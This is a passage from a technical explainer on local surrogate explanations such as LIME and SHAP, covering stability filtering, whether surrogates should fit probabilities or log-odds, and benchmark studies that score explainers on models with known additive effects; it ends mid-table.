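$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j\,(y_j - x_j^{\top}\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\bigl(\hat\phi(x^*) - x^{*\top}\beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_k|\beta_k| .$$

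The $y_j$ are recorded outcomes, not the teacher's outputs. The weights $S_j$ are largest for cases where the teacher $\hat\phi$ predicts outcomes similar to the new case's, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. The middle term pulls the prediction towards the teacher's, and the pull is stronger when the teacher has a greater advantage over an ordinary lasso (a larger $\mu$). If the teacher has no advantage, the method returns the ordinary lasso.

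On car fuel economy data, with the pretrained tabular model TabPFN as the teacher, the linear surrogate had a squared prediction error of 5.59, compared with 5.25 for the teacher and 10.81 for an ordinary lasso. The surrogate's slopes describe how features relate to outcomes among similar cases, so they can differ from how the teacher uses those features even when the predictions agree.

To measure stability, Craig and colleagues add normal noise to the fitting problem, repeat the fit 100 times, and count how often each feature has a non-zero slope. They use the largest amount of noise that keeps the median prediction error within 5 per cent of its original value. For one car, the original fit selected seven of eight features. Five of these appeared in at least 98 per cent of the refits, but the number of cylinders appeared in 75 per cent and horsepower in 70 per cent. In a breast tumour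 study covering 17,322 genes, the median local model contained 94 genes, but typically only 15 of them appeared in more than 90 per cent of the refits.

The noise makes a precise guarantee possible. Without it, a feature whose covariance moves from just below $\lambda$ to just above jumps from absent to present. If $\lambda = 0.040$ and the added noise in the covariance has a standard deviation of 0.01, moving the covariance from 0.039 to 0.041 raises the selection probability only from 46 to 54 per cent. Craig and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one training outcome changes from $y_i$ to $y_i'$, the selection probability of any feature changes by at most

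$$\frac{C\,|y_i - y_i'|}{\tau}\Bigl(n_{\text{eff}}^{-1/2} + L\,n_{\text{eff}}^{-1/4}\Bigr) ,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $L$ measures how strongly the teacher's prediction for the new case responds to a single training outcome. For a teacher that never used these training data, $L$ is zero. The proof treats the weights and penalties as fixed and requires that the neighbourhood contain no nearly collinear features. The constant $C$ depends on the data and has no stated value, so the bound shows how stability improves with more noise and more neighbours but doesn't give a usable number.

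Like S-LIME's test, the theorem guarantees repeatability and not recovery. A penalty large enough to exclude every feature would make all the selection probabilities nearly zero and easily satisfy the bound. Evidence about recovery comes from their simulations, in which the outcome depends on three features through

$$f(x) = (1 + x_3)\,x_1 + (1 - x_3)\,x_2 + 2x_3$$

plus random noise, and all other features are irrelevant. The table shows what happened when they kept only features selected in more than 90 per cent of the refits. The figures for used features found before filtering come from 50 simulated data sets and the others from ten.

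| Training cases | Features | Noise in outcomes | Used features found, before → after | False selections per explanation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 1 | 96% → 93% | 10.4 → 2.0 |
| 400 | 100 | 2 | 94% → 87% | 12.4 → 1.8 |
| 400 | 800 | 0.3 | 95% → 93% | 10.1 → 1.7 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.3 | 94% → 94% | 9.0 → 2.4 |

The unfiltered lasso selected nearly all the features the model used, but also about three times as many irrelevant ones. This is consistent with how Craig and colleagues set $\lambda$, since they used cross-validation, which tends to choose a small penalty. Filtering by selection frequency removed most of the false selections and few of the true ones. In these simulations, frequent selection was therefore a useful but imperfect sign that the model used a feature, as about two in five of the features that remained in the first row were false.

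Finding the right features was also easier than finding their local effects. Across all settings, the fitted slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ had correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 with the true gradients, but for $x_3$ the correlation was only 0.14 to 0.34. The true slope of $x_3$ is $2 + x_1 - x_2$, which can differ widely between cases with similar predicted outcomes. Because the method treats such cases as neighbours, the fitted slope for $x_3$ in each local model is roughly the average of their true slopes.

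## Should the surrogate predict probabilities or log-odds?

When the explained model is a classifier, the analyst also has to choose the scale of the surrogate's output. LIME fits a straight line to probabilities, so the surrogate can predict values below 0 or above 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting the line to the model's log-odds instead, or passing the line's output through an S-shaped curve so that the surrogate also predicts probabilities. Each option gives one coefficient per feature, but the coefficients can rank the features differently.

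### Three objectives

Let $s_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z'_{ij}$ be the surrogate's linear score for sample $i$, and let $\Lambda(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ be the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Without penalties, the three fits minimise

$$\text{linear, probabilities:}\quad \sum_i \pi_i\bigl(f(z_i) - s_i\bigr)^2,$$

$$\text{linear, log-odds:}\quad \sum_i \pi_i\Bigl(\log\tfrac{f(z_i)}{1-f(z_i)} - s_i\Bigr)^2,$$

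$$\text{logistic surrogate:}\quad -\sum_i \pi_i\Bigl[f(z_i)\log\Lambda(s_i) + \bigl(1-f(z_i)\bigr)\log\bigl(1-\Lambda(s_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The last expression is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. Nanavati and Prasad (2023) built explanation methods on the second and third objectives in *CLIMAX*. Their log-odds version keeps LIME's distance weights, and their cross-entropy version drops them. Both rebalance the perturbed samples so that every class appears among them. Nanavati and Prasad argue that such surrogates explain why the model chose one class over another, whereas LIME scores each class separately. This advantage is small with two classes, because their probabilities sum to 1 and LIME's coefficients for them therefore differ only in sign.

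The second and third objectives look like two ways to do the same thing, but they average differently. Setting the derivatives of the cross-entropy to zero gives

$$\sum_i \pi_i\bigl(f(z_i) - \Lambda(s_i)\bigr)z'_{ij} = 0$$

for each flag, and the same equation without $z'_{ij}$ for the intercept. The logistic surrogate therefore matches the model's mean probability over the samples with a flag on, and also over those with it off. It averages probabilities and expresses the result in log-odds, whereas the linear log-odds fit averages the log-odds themselves.

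*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses an example to show that averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give different results. If a model's log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability, their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which is equivalent to log-odds of only 1.05. Suppose the model gives these outputs when a flag is on, and always gives a probability of 0.50 when it is off. A surrogate with only this flag gives it a coefficient of 2 under the log-odds fit, 1.05 under the logistic fit and 0.24 under the probability fit. The log-odds and logistic fits agree if the model's log-odds are a sum of single-flag terms and the surrogate includes all of them.

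### Near 0 and 1

The objectives also differ in how heavily they weight samples on which the model is confident. If the surrogate's prediction is off by a small $\delta$ from the model's probability $p$, the error adds $\delta^2$ to the loss in the probability fit, about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$ in the logistic fit, and about $\delta^2/(p(1-p))^2$ in the log-odds fit. The table gives these added losses for a fixed small $\delta$, each relative to its value at $p = 0.50$.

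| Model's probability | Linear, probabilities | Logistic surrogate | Linear, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 25 | 640 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 250 | 63,000 |

A log-odds fit can give up accuracy near a probability of 0.50, where decisions often change, to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. *ExplainReduce* (2025) scores classifier surrogates by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the class probabilities. For small errors, this distance weights samples as cross-entropy does, but it stays bounded when the surrogate is badly wrong.

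At exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to clip the probabilities first, and the clipping limit then affects the coefficients. The running example, $f(z) = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3z_4$, outputs 0 for six of its 32 combinations and 1 for two. With equal weights, the fits give these coefficients:

| Target | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ and $z_4$, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
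| Log-odds, clipped at 0.001 and 0.999 | 4.57 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Log-odds, clipped at 0.0001 and 0.9999 | 5.72 | 4.34 | 2.44 |

The first word contributes 2.5 times as much as the second in the model, but only 1.3 times as much in the last row. Moving the limits still closer to 0 and 1 would bring the ratio closer to 1, because the few extreme outputs would dominate both coefficients. This model adds the contributions of its first two words on the probability scale, so fitting log-odds introduces a distortion that fitting probabilities avoids.

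Cross-entropy accepts outputs of 0 and 1 without clipping. However, if one flag perfectly separates the zeros from the ones, its coefficient grows without limit unless the analyst adds a penalty. With LIME's defaults for ten binned columns, the ridge penalty barely affects a linear fit on either scale, but the same penalty added to the cross-entropy shrinks each coefficient by nearly 30 per cent if the outputs stay near 0.01. A lasso also needs a different $\lambda$, since a value that suits slopes of 0.1 will exclude very few features when the slopes are 2 or 3.

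### When the explained model is a logistic regression

The log-odds fit works best when the model is a logistic regression, $f(z) = \Lambda(b + \sum_j w_jz_j)$. The log-odds are then exactly linear, so both the log-odds fit and the logistic surrogate recover every $w_j$. With Gaussian samples, the probability fit recovers the weights up to a common factor, because its slopes equal the average gradient of $f$. With 0/1 flags, its guarantee is weaker.

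Suppose the sampler keeps each flag independently with the same probability $q$. For two features $j$ and $k$, let $T$ be the intercept plus the contributions of all the other features in a random sample. The slope is the mean output with feature $j$ on minus the mean output with it off, and feature $k$ is on in a fraction $q$ of each group:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[q\bigl(\Lambda(T+w_j+w_k) - \Lambda(T+w_k)\bigr) + (1-q)\bigl(\Lambda(T+w_j) - \Lambda(T)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

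Since $\Lambda$ is increasing, both differences have the sign of $w_j$, and so does $\beta_j$. Exchanging $j$ and $k$ gives $\beta_k$. When one slope is subtracted from the other, the terms with both features on and both off cancel, leaving

$$\beta_j - \beta_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Lambda(T+w_j) - \Lambda(T+w_k)\bigr].$$

This is positive exactly when $w_j > w_k$. The surrogate therefore gets every sign right and orders the features correctly from most positive to most negative. Nothing in the proof is specific to the logistic curve, so the result holds for any strictly increasing function of a weighted sum.

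Software usually ranks features by absolute size, however, and that order can be wrong when a positive weight competes with a negative one. Take an intercept of −4, weights of 3 and −2, and an instance with both flags on. The model's log-odds are −3, which is a probability of 0.047. With $q = 0.9$, the slopes are

$$\beta_1 = 0.9\,\bigl[\Lambda(-3)-\Lambda(-6)\bigr] + 0.1\,\bigl[\Lambda(-1)-\Lambda(-4)\bigr] \approx 0.066,$$

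$$\beta_2 = 0.9\,\bigl[\Lambda(-3)-\Lambda(-1)\bigr] + 0.1\,\bigl[\Lambda(-6)-\Lambda(-4)\bigr] \approx -0.201.$$

The probability fit gives the feature with the smaller weight three times as much credit, while the log-odds fit returns 3 and −2. Removing the first feature moves the log-odds from −3 to −6, where the probability curve is almost flat, so the probability falls by only 0.045. Removing the second moves them to −1, where the curve is steeper, and the probability rises by 0.222. The probability fit's slopes are therefore reasonable estimates of how the probability changes, but wrong as estimates of the weights.

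The result depends on $q$:

| Probability of keeping each feature | Slope for weight 3 | Slope for weight −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.195 | −0.071 |
| 0.50 | 0.148 | −0.119 |
| 0.90 | 0.066 | −0.201 |
| close to 1 | 0.045 | −0.222 |

At $q = 1/2$, ranking the features by the absolute size of their slopes always gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute size of their weights, for any number of features. Adding the two slopes instead of subtracting them gives $\mathbb{E}[\Lambda(T+w_j+w_k) - \Lambda(T)]$, which has the sign of $w_j + w_k$, so the weight with the larger absolute size also gets the slope with the larger absolute size. In the example, the order reverses once $q$ exceeds 0.57. Narrowing the neighbourhood to make the explanation more local can therefore make it a worse guide to the weights.

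The features must also stay on at the same rate, which LIME's categorical columns generally don't. With the same intercept, a feature with a weight of 2.1 that stays on in 90 per cent of samples gets a slope of 0.14, while one with a weight of 2.0 that stays on in 10 per cent gets a slope of 0.37. The surrogate therefore ranks even two positive weights in the wrong order.

A linear surrogate fitted to probabilities can also predict values below 0 or above 1. In the example with $q = 0.9$, the surrogate predicts −0.016 for a sample without the first feature, where the model's output is 0.002. *LIMEtree* (2020) avoids this by using a regression tree as the surrogate, since each leaf outputs an average of the model's probabilities.

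### What additivity is worth

The main argument for log-odds is that some models add up their features on that scale and on no other. Besides logistic regression, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues point to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. By Bayes' rule, its odds are the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with the term for feature $j$ equal to

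$$\log\frac{P(x_j \mid \text{class } c)}{P(x_j \mid \text{not } c)} .$$

If debts are normally distributed among both defaulters and other customers, with means of 4 and 2 respectively and a standard deviation of 1, then debts of 4 add 2 to the log-odds of default regardless of the applicant's other features. Their effect on the probability of default depends on those features. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues therefore also ran LIME and SHAP on log-odds in their tests.

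*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives a practical reason to use log-odds. For a logistic regression, their Shapley values follow directly from the coefficients and the feature means, whatever the distribution of the data. The paper also gives the argument for probabilities, which is that most people use them and equal changes in log-odds don't produce equal changes in probability.

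Every probability threshold has an equivalent in log-odds. For decisions that use a fixed threshold, this weakens another common argument for the probability scale, that decisions depend on probabilities. The bank in the opening section refuses anyone above 0.20, which is −1.39 in log-odds, and the refused applicant's log-odds are 0. Each unit of debt adds 0.5, so she needs to cut her debts by 2.8 units. Extrapolating from the slope of the probability at her application, 0.125 per unit, gives a cut of only 2.4 units. That would leave her at 0.23, so the bank would refuse her again.

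Probabilities are the better scale when the explanation is used to judge expected loss. If a lender would lose all of a $10,000 loan in a default, a rise in the probability of default from 0.001 to 0.01 adds $90 to the expected loss, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.90 adds $4,000. The two changes are nearly equal in log-odds, at 2.3 and 2.2.

The same choice arises for language models, because the probability of a long passage is a product of many word probabilities and can be tiny. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes linear surrogates that predict the probability of the generated text, but one of its two quality measures is the fall in the text's log-probability. ContextCite, which a later section covers, fits its surrogate to log-odds.

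### Can people read logistic coefficients?

A log-odds explanation is useful only if its readers can interpret it. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that most people can't, even when the model is a small logistic regression. In their example, a feature has a coefficient of 1.61, which means that one more unit multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25, and a risk of 0.50 or more counts as high. To learn what one more unit would do, each has to convert their risk to odds, multiply by 5 and convert back. Alice's risk rises to 0.36 and Bob's to 0.63, so only Bob becomes high-risk, which isn't obvious from the coefficient they share.

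Dervovic and colleagues tested the point in a study with 36 skilled participants, who could not reliably reproduce the predictions of small logistic regressions from the coefficients. The participants did much better with an alternative that replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1:

$$\hat p = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\bigl(b + \textstyle\sum_j w_jx_j\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \alpha \approx 2.60 .$$

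This value of $\alpha$ minimises the squared gap between the line and the curve. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, which a reader can add directly to a risk. On public credit and bankruptcy data, the change slightly reduced the models' ability to rank cases and reduced the accuracy of their probabilities somewhat more.

The study is good evidence that people struggle to convert log-odds in their heads, but it doesn't show that a straight line suits every prediction. The straight line assigns a risk of zero to anyone whose original probability is below about 0.07. In the example with weights 3 and −2, it outputs 0 for the instance with or without the first feature, although that feature's new coefficient is 0.58. Many fraud and default models produce mostly low probabilities, so the simpler coefficients would often describe changes that the cut-off at zero hides.

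The objection is also weaker for local explanations, because each person gets a separate explanation. An analyst can fit the surrogate on log-odds and then report how much a particular change alters that person's probability, such as a rise of 0.26 for Alice and 0.38 for Bob. The fit stays additive, and the software does the conversion.

### Direct comparisons

Comparisons of the two scales are rare, and some change more than the scale. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that the order of the most important features across a data set differs between log-odds and probabilities. However, its probability attributions are rescaled log-odds attributions, which can differ from those computed directly on the probability. In the example with weights 3 and −2, suppose that removing both features gives the reference output. Multiplying the weights by one factor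 so that they sum to the change in probability gives 0.088 and −0.059, whereas the Shapley values of the probability itself are 0.148 and −0.119.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires every method in a comparison to explain the same output, to avoid a related mistake. Fidelity scores also depend on the scale. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), a surrogate can get a low error on probabilities by reproducing the predicted class and ignoring the others. Suppose a network's raw scores for three classes, before conversion to probabilities, are 8, 2 and 0, and a surrogate swaps the last two. The average absolute error is 1.33 on the raw scores but only 0.001 on the probabilities.

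The most direct test is in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), which ran KernelSHAP on both scales with the same queries. It explained small language models that answer a question by returning a probability for each option. Delaunay was motivated by saturation, where the model is so confident that removing evidence barely changes the probability. If a patient's notes contain two signs of an emergency, deleting one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay clipped the probabilities at 0.0001 and 0.9999, and found that making these limits ten times looser or tighter left the rankings almost unchanged.

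Delaunay told the models to classify a routine medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words, so that the correct explanation would be known. The table covers only the cases in which the models followed this instruction. In the last two columns, which concern pairs of words, a rule counts as recovered if the explanation identified the right pairs and correctly showed whether either word was enough or both were needed.

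| Rule | Cases | Code words ranked top: probability | Code words ranked top: log-odds | Rule recovered: probability | Rule recovered: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 28 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 28 | 100% | 100% | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two words | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |

The choice of scale made almost no difference to finding the words. Log-odds helped to identify substitutes, which Delaunay attributes to their making the saturated outputs more linear. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fully additive function has no pair effects to find. Log-odds probably helped by magnifying differences between probabilities such as 0.97 and 0.999. They did slightly worse when both words had to be present, where they also magnified meaningless variation near 0.

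On ordinary texts, neither scale was clearly better. Delaunay deleted the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell. Across four models, deleting the words chosen on log-odds lowered the log-odds more, but the falls in probability were statistically indistinguishable. The first result is weak evidence for log-odds, because an explanation has an advantage when it is tested on the scale it was fitted on. On yes/no questions about whether one sentence follows from another, where the smallest model was only moderately confident, deleting the words chosen on the probability scale lowered its probability by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.50 for log-odds.

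## How well do surrogates score on models whose effects are known?

Deleting the top-ranked words, as Delaunay did, shows that they matter to the model, but not how much each one contributes. A stricter test uses a model that adds up separate terms, so each feature's contribution can be read from the formula. The analyst records these contributions for one instance, lets the explainer query the model without seeing the formula, and compares the explainer's estimates with the recorded values.

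### The true scores

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues ran this test on two kinds of classifier in 2021. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) repeats the test and adds linear regression. The true scores are the additive terms introduced earlier, which are $w_jx_j$ for linear and logistic regression and the logarithm of each feature's likelihood ratio for Gaussian naive Bayes.

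For the two classifiers, the known effects are terms in the log-odds, so both studies applied the explainers to the log-odds. Rahnama notes in a summary that the comparison would otherwise be unfair. The choice between probabilities and log-odds therefore can't account for the results.

Other benchmarks define the true effects differently. OpenXAI uses the weights of a logistic regression, and Rahnama and colleagues object that these are the same for every instance. Another benchmark uses derivatives of the formula that generated the data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, point out that a feature can have a negative derivative and still make a positive contribution. For example, the term $10 - x$ falls as $x$ rises, but it contributes 8 when $x = 2$.

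### What each similarity measure rewards

These studies compare the two lists of numbers in three ways. *Spearman's rank correlation* compares only the order of the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Multiplying a whole list by a positive constant doesn't change it, but changing the sign of a term does, and the largest terms affect it most. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between the vectors, so any error in size increases it.

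Suppose the true scores of four features are 3.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how four imperfect explanations score. The rank correlations use absolute values, as in both Rahnama studies.

| Explanation | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (small terms reversed) | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.28 |
| 1.5, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 (everything halved) | 1 | 1 | 1.51 |
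| 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 (right order, nearly equal) | 1 | 0.66 | 2.31 |
| −3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (largest term has the wrong sign) | 1 | −0.97 | 6.00 |

The first explanation scores best by distance and worst by rank correlation. A loan applicant who read the last one would think the main reason for her refusal had counted in her favour, but it gets a perfect rank correlation because taking absolute values discards the sign.

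Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation because people usually see explanations as ranked lists and because different explainers use different scales. They acknowledge that the correlation can be low for every explainer when a table has many unimportant features, since the order of those features is mostly random. They expect an accurate explainer's correlation to average above 0.7 and never fall below 0.5.

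In both studies, the best-scoring method depended on the measure. For logistic regression in the 2021 study, permutation importance had the highest rank correlation, but LIME scored highest on the other two measures. In the 2023 study, LIME scored highest on rank correlation, permutation importance on cosine similarity and SHAP on Euclidean similarity.

### Scores on three kinds of model

The 2021 study used 20 tabular classification datasets, and the 2023 study used the same 20 plus 20 tabular regression datasets. Both studies ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 5,000 samples per explanation. They also ran local permutation importance, the replacement measure described in the opening section. The next table gives the average rank correlation with the true scores.

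| Explained model | Study | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2023 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression | 2021 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 2023 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Naive Bayes | 2021 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Naive Bayes | 2023 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP perform adequately on linear regression but fail on the two classifiers, and so should not be trusted for high-stakes classification in their current state. Scores also vary widely between instances, which the averages do not show. On the Adult income data, LIME's explanations of a logistic regression ranged from the best possible score to the worst.

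The differences between explainers are less informative. In the 2023 results, the three methods did not differ significantly for either classifier ($p = 0.83$). They did for linear regression ($p = 0.03$), but in the follow-up comparison the only significant difference was between SHAP and permutation importance.

LIME's score of 0.89 on linear regression is about what the theory predicts. For a standardised, normally distributed feature with quartile bins, LIME multiplies the slope by −1.69, −0.43, 0.43 or 1.69, depending on the instance's bin. Two features with a slope of 1 and values of 0.7 and 2.5 have true scores of 0.7 and 2.5, but LIME gives both 1.69 because both values are in the top bin. LIME therefore gets the broad order right but loses the differences between values in the same bin.

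The low scores on logistic regression are harder to understand. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so an explainer that can only query the model cannot distinguish it from a linear regression. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP failed because they fit straight lines to probabilities, but this contradicts their set-up, in which the explainers received log-odds.

They also blame poor predictive performance for the low scores on the Titanic and HR tables. That seems unlikely, because the true scores come from the model itself, whether or not it predicts well. Their logistic regression for the Haberman data was right only 66 per cent of the time, yet LIME scored 0.70 on it. Across all 20 tables, the scores tended to be lower for the more accurate logistic regressions.

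### Categorical columns

Separating the tables by column type gives a better clue. Six of the 20 classification tables contain only numerical features, and the other 14 include at least two categorical ones. The average published logistic regression scores for each group are as follows.

| Explainer | Numerical only, 2021 | Numerical only, 2023 | Some categorical, 2021 | Some categorical, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
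| LIME | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Permutation importance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

On numerical tables, LIME recovers logistic regressions almost as well as linear ones. Nearly all of the failure comes from tables with categorical columns, as does the drop in average scores between the two studies. On each of the six numerical tables, permutation importance scored the same to three decimals in both studies. The second study probably handled categorical columns differently, but it doesn't describe a change that would explain the drop.

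Part of the problem is how the test defines the true scores for such columns. Both studies used one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical feature into one 0/1 column per category. The column for any category that doesn't apply to the instance is 0, so its true score $w_jx_j$ is also zero. LIME and SHAP give it a nonzero score because they compare the instance with other possible values.

Suppose a bank's logistic regression has one column for each loan purpose, and the applicant wants to buy a car.

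| Column | Share of customers | Weight | True score | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Holiday | 30% | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.27 |
| Business | 10% | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

Both explanations have a rank correlation of −0.87 with the true scores, although both follow correctly from the model's weights. LIME gives −1.5 to the business column because switching that column on would add 1.5 to her log-odds. This effect is sensible to report, but the true scores measure something different.

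One-hot columns have more than one valid decomposition, although Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend their true scores as the only decomposition that the model uses. Adding 1 to all three weights and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves the prediction for every real application unchanged but raises the car column's true score from 0.2 to 1.2.

The mismatch should produce low scores for any additive model with one-hot columns, including linear regression. When Rahnama and colleagues converted numerical features to categorical ones step by step in synthetic data, the scores for linear regression fell, but the scores of LIME and SHAP for logistic regression fell only slightly. The same 14 tables had also produced moderate scores in 2021. The definition of the truth therefore probably explains only part of the failure.

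### Where zero lies

The position of zero also matters for numerical features. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were puzzled that rescaling the data before training changed the scores for logistic regression much more than for naive Bayes, even though the models' predictive accuracy hardly changed. For logistic regression, permutation importance averaged 0.55 on standardised data and 0.17 when they rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1. For naive Bayes, it averaged 0.629 and 0.626.

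The two definitions of the true score account for this. One is $w_jx_j$, which changes with the scaling even if the model's predictions don't, because standardising puts a feature's zero at its mean and rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 puts it at the minimum. The other, for naive Bayes, is a ratio of two densities. Changing the feature's units multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels, so the score stays the same.

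Naive Bayes has a different mismatch, because the true score and the Shapley value are zero at different points. In the previous section's example, debts have a mean of 4 among defaulters and 2 among other customers, with a standard deviation of 1. The true score is $2(x - 3)$, which is zero halfway between the two means. If one customer in five defaults, average debts are 2.4, and the Shapley value is $2(x - 2.4)$. A customer with debts of 3 therefore has a true score of zero and a Shapley value of 1.2. A fairer test would subtract each term's average before comparing, at least for SHAP and permutation importance. It would also treat the columns of one categorical feature as a unit.

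### Results that remain unexplained

If the explained function is linear, with average feature values $\bar{x}_j$, permutation importance is $w_j(\bar{x}_j - x_j)$ and the Shapley value is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$. These differ only in sign, and the rank correlation ignores signs. SHAP and permutation importance should therefore get nearly the same score on every linear regression, but on the earthquake data, which has only three features, SHAP scored 0.85 and permutation importance −0.11.

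The explanations may have been more alike than their scores. Rahnama and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and measured the change in output, then did the same with the lowest-ranked features. On six of the regression tables, SHAP and permutation importance had identical results to two decimals on both measures, so they probably ranked the features in almost the same order. Yet their rank correlations with the truth differed on all six, for example 0.93 and 0.997 on one of the robot-arm data sets. The difference may come from how the study calculated the scores.

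SHAP should also have scored almost exactly 1 on standardised data, where $\bar{x}_j = 0$ and SHAP values equal the true scores. Its average cosine similarity for linear regression was 0.08, which is very hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.92. Permutation importance had an average cosine of −0.34. Absolute values can't produce a negative cosine, so the cosine measure must have used signed scores. Because permutation importance subtracts the original output from the altered one, an exact result would then have scored −1.

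Sample size also affected the scores. For the classifiers, explanation accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 5,000, but on the donor and loan data it dropped sharply at 7,000. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that more samples widen the neighbourhood. But in LIME, the sampler and the bandwidth determine the neighbourhood, and extra samples should only reduce the noise.

These inconsistencies make the exact averages unreliable. The scores on numerical tables are more credible because they fit the theory and are mostly consistent between the two studies.

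### Thousands of synthetic formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer tested a wider range of formulas. They generated 2,000 random models, each a sum of terms such as $e^{x_4}$ or $\log(x_1x_4)$, and drew every feature independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Because a term can involve several features, their algorithm, MatchEffects, groups terms that share features and compares the total contribution of each group.

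In the running example, the third and fourth words form one group, because the term $0.3\,z_3z_4$ uses both. The surrogate's two coefficients of 0.15 add up to 0.3, so it gets a perfect score for this group. The test checks whether an explainer finds a group's total contribution, but not whether it divides that total correctly within the group.

An explainer could exploit this by putting every feature into one group. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second score for how closely the explainer's feature sets match the model's. For each pair of matched sets, they divide the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets, then average the results. The phrase $z_3z_4$ gets 0.5 because the explanation lists its two words separately.

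The explainers' errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP was the most accurate overall. LIME and MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training points that a forest treats as similar, ranked in one order by cosine distance and the opposite order by Euclidean distance. A later abstract, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, reports that all the explainers eventually fail, especially when features interact.

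Many of the models did not produce an explanation at all:

| Explainer | Models explained |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 91% |
| Partial dependence | 82% |
| MAPLE | 80% |
| SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features | 40% |
| LIME | 39% |

MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory. LIME, SHAP and partial dependence mostly failed because they queried models at points where the formula was undefined. LIME was probably especially prone to this because, when features aren't binned, it draws from a normal distribution that extends beyond the data. For a feature that is uniform between −1 and 1, about 4 per cent of draws fall below −1, so a model with the term $\log(1 + x)$ would be undefined for about 200 of 5,000 samples. SHAP, by contrast, replaces removed features with values from real rows, so each column stays within its observed range.

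These failures bias the comparison, because the results for each explainer cover only the models it could handle. LIME's error seems to fall as the number of features rises, but Carmichael and Scheirer explain that this is because LIME succeeded only on the simpler of the large models. Its results are therefore too favourable. Comparing explainers only on models they could all handle would be fairer.

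The scoring also favours SHAP in how it handles averages. Shapley values measure contributions relative to an average, so Carmichael and Scheirer add each group's true average back before comparing. The Shapley values in a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average, even if its features interact, so exact Shapley values would have no error on any model in the test after this correction. SHAP's growing error must therefore come from estimation, either because the software samples only some combinations of features or because it drops some features.

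LIME's errors come instead from multiplying a slope by the feature's value, which can't reproduce a curved term. If the term is $x^2$ and the samples are symmetric around zero, LIME's slope and contribution are both zero, although the true contribution at $x = 0.9$ is 0.81. SHAP would subtract the term's average and return $0.81 - 0.33 = 0.48$, so adding the average back gives the right answer. More samples would reduce SHAP's error but not LIME's error on curved terms.

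Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data. In the next table, the generalised additive models (GAMs) add up smooth curves, and the networks add up the outputs of smaller networks. The scores are average cosine distances, so 0 is perfect and 1 means the explanation is perpendicular to the truth.

| Data set | Model | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence | SHAP |
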